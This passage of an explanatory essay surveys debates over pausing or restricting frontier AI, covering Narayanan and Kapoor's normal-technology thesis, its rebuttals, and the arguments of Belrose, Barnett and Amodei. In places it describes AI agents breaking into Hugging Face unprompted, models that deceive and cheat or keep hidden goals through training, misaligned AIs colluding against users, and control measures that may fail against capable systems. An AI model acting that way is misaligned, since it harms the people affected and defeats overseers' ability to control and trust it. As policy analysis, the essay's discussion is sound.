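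Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has left the underlying disagreement unclear. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would, his main objection is the difficulty of getting an agreement, and better verification might persuade him. If he would not, he must be relying on AI's benefits and on his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong.

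## The case that AI is a normal technology and should not be restricted at the source

Amodei, Lifland and MIRI disagree about how far to restrict AI, but they would all restrict it at the source, through the companies that train frontier models. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the wrong place to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that society can control AI much as it has controlled earlier technologies. Governments would regulate how people use AI and strengthen whatever a criminal or a faulty system might damage.

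Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they object to the idea that it is an exception. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. The prediction is what they consider the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

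### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Finally, the technology spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Research can advance very fast at the first stage without speeding up the later ones.

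The main historical example for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

People adopt a technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting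 who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI learns from experience more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to make them safe enough for one set of conditions before they could collect data in harder ones.

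Counting users is also a poor way to measure a technology's effect. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old and doesn't show how quickly use has grown since.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses these stages to argue that most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than while companies develop it. On this view, governments have many chances to shape the results after a company has trained a model, and can worry less about how fast models improve.

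### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who fear superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans can change the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not, though the two differ very little biologically. Modern humans have more power because they have better knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two, so they call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

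Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, a capable system would have to acquire a great deal of power and then use it against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to align it with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in alignment and would instead try to keep AI systems from gaining power.

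They also made two testable predictions. They do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think computers beat people at chess because the game rewards very fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting may soon face a serious test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, has projected that language models will match the best humans by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, models would have to do much better than that. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because most experiments ask people to change an opinion or give up a small sum, and people have little to lose by doing either.

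Narayanan was still making the case in October 2026, in an interview for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. According to the programme's introduction, he thinks AI is similar enough to past technological revolutions that society has a road map.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from older fields of engineering. They think that having a person approve every action, which is how people often picture human control, rarely works, because the person either approves everything without looking or loses business to a less careful competitor. Instead, auditors can test a system before and after release, and operators can monitor it and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the security principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make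 its actions reversible, and a simple, reliable AI can supervise a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI in these ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor give alignment a smaller role because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could serve an advertiser or a criminal trying to steal a password, and the criminal's own software combines the email with the other steps of the attack. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training are therefore more useful than a model that refuses to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same kinds of defence against a misaligned system. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and regard deceptive models as an important engineering problem that developers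 can work on with AI's help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition necessarily makes companies careless. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo had the strongest safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They attribute this partly to regulators' power to revoke licences. They admit that social media went differently, because researchers found it hard to trace harms to particular products and regulators were slow to act.

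Their analysis leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate treatment. This is a serious gap, because Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown is competition with China, and the armed forces may be the customers least willing to wait to adopt AI.

### Misuse and the dilemma for governments

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in a 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital may need years to change how it works before it benefits from a new model, but a criminal can use the model on the day it comes out. Their case on misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on how much governments do to strengthen defences.

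Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can coherently accept their account of the economy and reject their account of safety, because they use largely different arguments for the two. On the economy, they argue that better models will not remove the obstacles to adoption. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without fully aligning it, and that doing so does not seem especially hard. If AI's effects on employment grow slowly, that would therefore be poor evidence for their views on safety.

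They also think governments face a dilemma over who should control AI. Concentrating control makes sense if superintelligence is coming, since officials can watch a handful of developers much more easily than thousands. But if AI is a normal technology, the main danger comes from people who use it for their own ends, and concentrating control makes that worse by giving a few companies and officials too much power. Wide access helps more people defend themselves and compete with the largest firms, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

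Because compromise would not remove the conflict, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments instead prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also argue that governments should avoid limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which they consider a core principle of liberal democracy. Under this principle, licensing models requires a stronger justification than funding defences.

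### The case against nonproliferation

The practical objection is that governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have published the code, data and methods they used to train capable models. Large firms and states can easily afford to train their own, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and inspecting large data centres becomes less effective as developers need less computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments would need increasingly draconian measures to keep control.

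MIRI's draft treaty supports this point, since MIRI added a ban on some research to keep better algorithms from undermining its limits on training. MIRI considers the ban justified because it thinks the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely will see the ban as a strong reason to reject the treaty.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would do harm even where governments could enforce it. Fewer companies would supply models, so many products would depend on the same one and share its flaws, just as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on restricting access to dangerous models would also have little protection if somebody stole one, or if a new training method made them cheap to train. Only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the deep access that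 much safety work requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that centralised safety measures could give AI systems more power, which is the outcome the two most want to avoid. A company that trusts its model to detect bad intentions may let it read a user's search history or other private data for context. The company might also give the model more independence, because it considers the model better trained in safety than its users.

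The objection about concentration applies much more to some policies than to others. Licences and bans on open-weight models favour companies that already have advanced models. A cap on research computing, or Amodei's waiting period, would mainly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. A long pause would fall in between, since the Berkeley researchers who propose one admit that it would protect the companies whose models were already approved. All of these policies face the enforcement problem, but supporters of a cap or waiting period can mostly answer the charge that their policy would create a monopoly.

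### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by whether each would still help if a superintelligence arrived. They call three of the four groups "no regret" policies because these would be useful whatever happens with AI.

One group of no-regret policies protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds the knowledge and capacity that later defences will need. Under it, governments would fund more research on risks, hire technical experts, cooperate internationally, improve public understanding of AI and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent. The remaining group consists of direct preparations, including early-warning systems, defences against known dangers, incentives for defenders such as software developers to use AI, mandatory reports of harmful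 incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.

The fourth group of measures would promote competition (partly through open releases of models), make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make a world of normal AI more resilient, but admit that the measures might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue them cautiously and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect.

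A government can reverse some of these measures fairly easily, for example by merging two regulators or ending a subsidy. But once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can take back the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this when they explain why some people want to ban such models. Their advice to proceed cautiously is therefore much harder to follow for open releases than for the other measures.

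### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he had read on the subject. He agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising wages even for radiologists, whose jobs had once seemed vulnerable. He was much more worried about safety, because models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

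In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor define extraordinary measures by three features, each a matter of degree.

- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen, especially when a less restrictive policy could deal with them.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses.
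- It bypasses the ordinary process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Amodei's waiting period has the first, since it would apply before a model had hurt anyone, but not the third, since he wants Congress to pass it as a law. Whether it has the second depends on which danger the law is meant to prevent. If the law is meant to stop terrorists from misusing a model, it burdens the developer for other people's crimes. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without direction from any outside criminal. A rule against that kind of accident would fall on the company that caused it, as safety rules in most industries do. The definition is therefore a stronger argument against restrictions aimed at misuse than against those aimed at misalignment.

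Narayanan and Kapoor also ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers may travel and work. Without clear limits, they expect governments to demand more power each time AI improves, and again when the next powerful technology appears. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. This gave inspectors a physical bottleneck, though enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no such bottleneck for AI. The Berkeley researchers who want to build a pause mechanism into chips disagree, because very few companies can make the machines that print advanced chips.

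Some supporters of restrictions have now answered the question. MIRI proposes exact limits on training runs and chips, and Amodei proposes a waiting period of set length. These answers do not entirely remove the worry about escalation, because MIRI also wants controls on research and Amodei would let an agency extend the wait.

#### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Narayanan and Kapoor give two cases in which American politicians first proposed restrictions that were too broad. In one, Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing with a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law, which applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

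The government also tried to limit encryption, the software that keeps messages secret, because criminals could use it to hide from the police. Officials restricted its export, proposed a built-in way for the authorities to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions. Encryption later made online shopping and banking possible.

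These cases show that officials who fear a technology's misuse can overlook its benefits. They are weaker evidence about the size of AI's risks. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and its wide availability could not have given a small group the means to kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor also include an example on the other side, in which Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. So the two argue only that governments should not impose new restrictions automatically, and do not claim that history rules out all of them.

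#### What they would accept

The two sides agree more on some immediate measures than the language of the dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary agreements to test models before release fairly mild, and think such tests could give defenders more time if companies do them well. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention on which reasonable people can differ, but doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. Temporary limits on access to the most advanced systems might also help in the short run. They support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

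People who hold this view would oppose a permanent system in which officials decide which models anyone may publish, partly because open-weight and widely available models trail the frontier by only a few months. If a restriction delays access to a capability by no more than that, they think governments should focus mainly on preparing for when everyone has it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's greatest difficulty is political. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their own security. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at coordinating such work. When they replied to Thompson, they could point to little concrete federal action, even on measures that both camps supported. The United States has since adopted a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is the sort of defence they recommend,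 but it covers only one danger. They want to repair ordinary policymaking, and warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to adopt harsher and less effective controls. Supporters of restrictions can respond to that warning by arguing that temporary limits could reduce the risk if resilience takes years to build.

### The AI Futures Project's rebuttal

The most detailed attack on the whole thesis is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025 with Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who also helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor judge the speed of adoption by cautious institutions. Hospitals took little interest in complicated prediction tools, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose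 from 19% to 79% in a year. Workers adopted the technology on their own, sometimes against their employers' rules.

These surveys have the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor identified, since they count AI users without measuring how much AI changes their work. The AI Futures Project has a better argument, based on who adopts AI. In its scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for research immediately, since it faces few regulations and its staff are unusually good at using the model. If that research produces much more capable models, slow adoption in hospitals and factories will do little to protect anyone.

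Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. It would still need experiments, data, customers and permission to act. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project accepts that the process may be gradual, but points out that exponential growth is also gradual and can still become extremely fast.

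Alexander and his colleagues reject the attack on the word "superintelligence" because similar reasoning could be used to deny that any machine is larger than a person. Size has no single measure, and a long thin snake may be larger than a human in one respect and smaller in another. Yet everyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. They think superintelligence will be just as obvious in an AI that is far enough ahead of humans.

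This seems to answer the claim of incoherence. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that intelligence does not automatically bring power. But their comparison between AI and people who use AI is less reassuring when the people add nothing to what the AI does. They accept that this has already happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than follow the computer's advice.

The two groups also disagree about control. The AI Futures Project values audits and monitoring while AI is roughly as capable as humans, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security relies on knowing which programs can be trusted. Alexander and his colleagues think AI developers will be more like an intelligence agency, which has to guard against disloyal staff as well as break-ins. They add that if the attackers' AI and the defenders' AI were both misaligned, giving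 defenders better models would not help, and the two systems might even cooperate against their users.

On nonproliferation, the group denies that it wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects corporate models to become dangerous first and would direct most rules at them, or at states through treaties. Such rules could reduce the power of large companies as well as the risk of misalignment. The group also questions whether spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. Officials trying to cut off terrorists' money, for example, would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This objection is fair when officials need to impose a rule quickly, but it does not answer the worry that many products will share one model's flaws.

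Despite these disagreements, the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies", because both sides support transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point and thought he had mostly talked past them, but they agreed that shared policies mattered more than shared beliefs.

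### If change comes faster than they expect

If AI improved and spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, their economic forecast would be wrong, but they designed most of their policies to help in that case too. Early warnings, better computer security and protection for whistleblowers would be more useful in a rapid transition, but governments would have less time to build these defences and might finish too late. The case for slowing the leading companies would therefore be stronger, even for someone who thought resilience was the better long-term policy.

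Some critics of the normal-technology thesis support similar policies for the opposite reason. They think AI is so unlike earlier technologies that hostile states and criminals will soon have dangerous new abilities, and they conclude that democracies must not hold back their own defenders. This argument supports spending on defence and giving defenders early access to strong models, but it doesn't justify giving everyone open access. People who make it often want the United States and its allies to keep control of the technology. The argument also depends on defenders being able to trust their own AI, which people worried about misalignment doubt.

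The forecast of slow change can be a problem for resilience even if it is right. The Knight First Amendment Institute reply lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with the weakest defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that organisations like these adopt new technology slowly, and attackers don't have to wait for them. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines before defenders caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. The slower the weakest organisations are to adopt defensive AI, the more they would benefit from a few months' delay.

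The idea that risks come mainly from deployment has also become harder to defend, because no customer had deployed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that an agent with tools and a route to the internet is already in use, and that OpenAI should have contained it with the ordinary security methods they recommend. But a regulator who wanted to prevent such an accident would have to set rules for what happens inside AI companies before release. Embedded evaluators and mandatory incident reports would fit with the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, but a general power to stop training would not, unless the evidence of danger became much stronger.

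A wrong forecast could do the most harm with open-weight models, because a government could not undo their release. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prepare for a change of course therefore has a reason to demand more testing before an open release than for a model that stays on a company's own servers, which the company can still withdraw.

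## The case that a pause would make catastrophe more likely

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions partly because they doubt that AI will escape human control. Other opponents of a pause take that danger seriously and think a pause would increase it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the best-known version of their argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023).

She wrote it for a debate that Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worried about AI discuss what to do about it. That March, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause. Scott Alexander, who surveyed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and that many had signed the letter. Yet he also reported that the organisers could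 not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. The participants disagreed about whether a better pause was possible and whether it would help.

### Safety research needs capable models

Belrose first argues that developers need trial and error, because nobody gets a complicated system right on the first attempt. They have to watch what a model does wrong, correct it and try again. A pause at the level of GPT-4, then the strongest model, would have confined safety researchers to models that she thought developers could already align fairly well.

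She thought the field had already been through something like a pause. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran experiments on toy systems. She thought this work did little good and may have done harm by spreading mistaken ideas that no experiment could correct. She also argued that the techniques used to make chatbots helpful and harmless had probably made them more capable too, so safety research might not get far while capabilities work was paused. Daniel Filan, another participant, thought she was too hard on the early theorists, and replied that Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) she had criticised, had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

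Belrose was optimistic about alignment because of what she called the white-box argument. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with the cells of a human brain. During training, an algorithm repeatedly works out which small change to each number would most improve the model's score and makes those changes. Belrose argued that a model can hardly trick this process, because it acts on everything inside the model, including any hidden plan. A secret plan to kill people does nothing to win good ratings from human reviewers, so she argued that training would probably remove it. Several critics answered that training could instead produce a model that says the right things to people who have power over it while keeping different goals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate never settled the point.

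Trial and error also requires gradual progress. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable and people have no time to test and correct them. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can use the older, well-tested model to help align the new one. In 2023 she expected gradual progress by default, because each gain in a model's performance takes much more computing power than the last. She feared that a pause would make progress less gradual by creating an overhang.

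### How an overhang builds up

If governments stop companies from training new models, engineers can still design better chips. Belrose noted that the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could put the whole gain into their next training run.

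Even if the resulting models were no better than the ones companies would have built without a pause, reaching them in one step would be dangerous because companies would not have had the models in between on which to find and fix problems.

Capabilities would also rise somewhat during the pause. A trained model gives better answers when it has enough computing power to try several approaches and check its own work, so cheaper chips would improve existing models even if nobody trained new ones. Researchers would probably also keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Belrose's figures cover only hardware, so they understate the overhang if that research continues.

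The
size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, chips would improve by only about 15% in six months. Astral Codex Ten still counts overhang as a reason against even a six-month pause, arguing that progress would come in a single jump at the end. That seems exaggerated if chips only get better, but more plausible if companies spend the six months filling new data centres with them.

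Governments could also lift a pause in stages. Belrose doubted they would, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and there would be political pressure to end it quickly. Even a gradual exit would make computing power available faster than if there had been no pause. Her argument therefore applies strongly to a long pause that ends abruptly but only weakly to one that lasts a few weeks or months.

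### A partial pause and a global one

Belrose assumed that, in practice, a pause would cover only the United States and some of its allies. She expected some companies in those countries to break the law by renting chips abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely. She also expected governments outside the pause to invest heavily in AI to get ahead. In the pausing countries, safety research would need official approval because it might also improve capabilities, and companies would look for gaps in the definition of a frontier model. In time, countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not.

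Belrose thought it highly unlikely that every important country would join a pause, since each would gain a great deal by refusing or cheating. Supporters of a pause sometimes cite the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Belrose answered that advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons, and probably more powerful than nuclear weapons, which the great powers raced to build.

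In a comment under her essay, she added that she would oppose a global pause even if governments could achieve one. Enforcing it would take something like a world government, and she thought its powers would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe.

Belrose has two independent objections. She argues that a pause that leaves some countries out would shift the work to less careful developers, and that a pause that includes every country would require dangerous powers to enforce. Showing that the United States and China could reach an agreement would answer only her prediction that a global pause will not happen. Even if a treaty could be enforced without tyranny, countries would still have to be persuaded to sign it. Her points about overhang and the need for capable models apply to both kinds of pause.

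It is also hard to close the gaps in a pause without making abuse of government power more likely, because the natural remedy is to inspect more sites and forbid more research. MIRI's draft treaty does both, and Scher and his colleagues at MIRI admit that a government could abuse these powers. Joe Carlsmith, who generally favours being able to slow AI down, shares the concern in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks states could watch chips with tolerable methods, but would need much more frightening surveillance to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms.

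Carlsmith worries less about pauses within one country, because the official who can stop a project does not have to control the AI. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. Rival states would find it harder to keep these roles separate. An international body that judged whether a new model was safe would need to see the developer's secrets, and the United States would assume the secrets would leak to China. States might then merge their work into a single project, or one dominant power might impose the rules on everyone else, and either would concentrate power.

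Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship. Global treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and he expects people who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of tyranny, but it depends on his prediction that a long pause would collapse, so it offers little reassurance to people who want one.

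### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Matthew Barnett, another participant, was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He was more worried that it would become indefinite, and he sorted past moratoria by whether they had done so.

| Soon lifted | Became lasting bans |
|---|---|
| Scientists' voluntary halt to research on recombined DNA (1974) | Halt to above-ground nuclear tests (1958), which a treaty made law in 1963 |
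| Halt to research that makes viruses more dangerous (2014) | Moratoria on human cloning in many countries |
| US drug regulator's partial halt to genetic screening (2013) | Moratoria on editing genes that people pass on to their children |

The nuclear case is more complicated than Barnett's summary suggests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, so the treaty revived a moratorium that had broken down. The treaty also allowed both countries to test underground.

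Barnett described three ways AI could end up under an indefinite ban. Governments might pass one outright. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month halt became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that the effect is the same, as with nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant remained legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%.

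He thought officials would extend an AI pause by default because nobody knows how to prove a model is safe. If the main fear is that a model hides its intentions, passing a test will not reassure anyone. Overhang makes this worse, because the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in capability officials must expect when they lift it, and the more reason they have to wait.

Barnett argued that the benefits of a pause shrink as it goes on, while its drawbacks grow. Each extra year of research and deliberation adds less than the one before. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so a government has to control more people to prevent the same training run. He estimated that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which is also the upper limit in MIRI's later treaty. That much computing cost only around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware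 about ten times as expensive, technical progress might bring the price back down in only a decade.

Barnett doubted that countries would cooperate for that long, and cited tax havens as a reason. Governments broadly agree that they lose money to tax havens but have not got rid of them, because a small country can gain so much by becoming one. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more. He concluded that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, and that the damage to institutions might outlast the pause. He was also concerned about the cures and prosperity that people would miss in the meantime. He was sympathetic to some regulation, including compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

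Zach Stein-Perlman replied that states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, the need for a police state is mainly a reason to expect the pause to end. David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the debate, said afterwards that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But Manheim did not believe a policy would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant.

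Barnett's historical examples show that a temporary halt can become permanent, but they do not support a figure as high as 50%. Few companies stood to make money from human cloning or from nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whereas some of the world's richest companies would lobby to end an AI pause. American nuclear power is a more worrying precedent, because an industry with money and customers failed for decades to get the rules relaxed. Astral Codex Ten adds the example of California's housing rules, which have almost stopped new building even though California is not a police state.

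Alexander feared a very long pause because he thought the world was in more danger without AI. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends in death or serious decline within a century at more than 50%, mostly because of engineered diseases. He still thought that short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer.

### Pauses designed to avoid the backlash

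Some participants proposed what Alexander calls a surgical pause. The leading companies would continue until just before they could build dangerous AI, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. Researchers would have strong models to study, and less careful developers would not take the lead. However, nobody might recognise the right moment to stop or know how far behind the rivals are.

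For many of the cases he models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends rapid progress to human-level capability, then a brief pause before full deployment. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die of other causes if it never arrives. His calculation deliberately leaves out future generations. Carlsmith considers that a glaring omission and would accept a longer delay.

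Manheim preferred a conditional pause, in which companies would stop building new frontier models until governments had set up an agency to examine them. Small models and trivial new uses of existing ones would get quick approval. He also argued that treaties can work without being perfect. Arms-control agreements have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and countries have successfully banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, pointed to the countries that had built nuclear weapons anyway, and Manheim came away thinking a full moratorium would be harder than he had expected.

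Carlsmith offers a different reason to hope for an agreement. Suppose each of two countries believes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each should race if its rival is racing, but racing while the rival holds back would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which is hardly worth an advantage over the rival. Neither side would then want to cheat on a pause that it expected the other to keep. The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument fails if either government thinks the danger is exaggerated, as Trump said it was in September 2026.

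Lifland's November 2026 plan has the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. A similar idea had already come up in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, where Belrose objected that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that a global agreement will follow, and that a pause that doesn't lead to one could be worse than no pause. Lifland partly answers this by saying that the US should resume development if the talks fail. By then it would have given up some of its lead, though the overhang would be small if the talks failed quickly.

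Limits on chips are the most direct answer to overhang. In a footnote to the revised essay, Belrose acknowledged that the campaign group PauseAI expected to need hardware restrictions eventually, but most proposals in 2023 dealt only with training. The chip-based pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in 2026 would prevent most of the hardware for a sudden jump from being built. More efficient training methods could still accumulate unless governments also controlled research, and the fear of intrusive enforcement is most justified for those controls.

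Researchers could still study existing models during a halt to training, which weakens Belrose's worry about research. Anthropic's voluntary delay, though it will last only weeks or months, shows what a company can do in the meantime. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. MIRI would answer that the hardest problems appear only in much stronger models. Belrose partly agrees, since she also thinks researchers can learn only a limited amount from weak models. She concludes that developers should proceed in small steps, while MIRI concludes that they should stop.

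### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was fundamentally untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for companies to slow down, but in November he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's reasons overlap only partly with Belrose's. Both fear that a pause would hand the lead to others, which for Amodei means authoritarian states. She also fears the powers needed to enforce a global pause, whereas his other two reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. A universal, well-enforced treaty would therefore remove only the first of his three reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would reject a full pause even with such a treaty.

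He reconciles the two positions by arguing that the size of the risk depends on what people do. If careful work lowers the odds of disaster, it makes sense to take more time over that work while continuing to build. He dislikes the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, in which going slowly would gain nothing and the only choice would be whether to build AI at all. He also expects well-made AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and a halt would delay that defence too.

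Amodei's plan avoids several of the problems Belrose described. Companies would keep training models. According to Diario TI, the waiting period would not apply to safety work, so researchers could study the newest model immediately. A delay of 60 to 90 days would create little overhang. Amodei would also limit China's supply of chips and its remote access to data centres, which would make it harder to escape the rules by renting computing power in another country.

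Amodei's plan could still turn into a halt. He has not proposed values for his capability thresholds. If safety research failed to keep up, companies would remain blocked with no end date, much as Barnett predicted for any rule that requires proof of safety. Amodei avoids this outcome only by assuming that safety research will succeed.

### What has changed since 2023

Belrose's claim that a pause would leave researchers with too little to study is now much weaker. Amodei agrees it was true in 2023. He compares working on the alignment of the models that existed then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he describes the models of 2026 as a gold mine for safety research, because they can act on their own, deceive and cheat. Although he has a commercial interest in studying strong models instead of pausing, the Hugging Face break-in alone gave researchers far more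 to examine than GPT-4 did.

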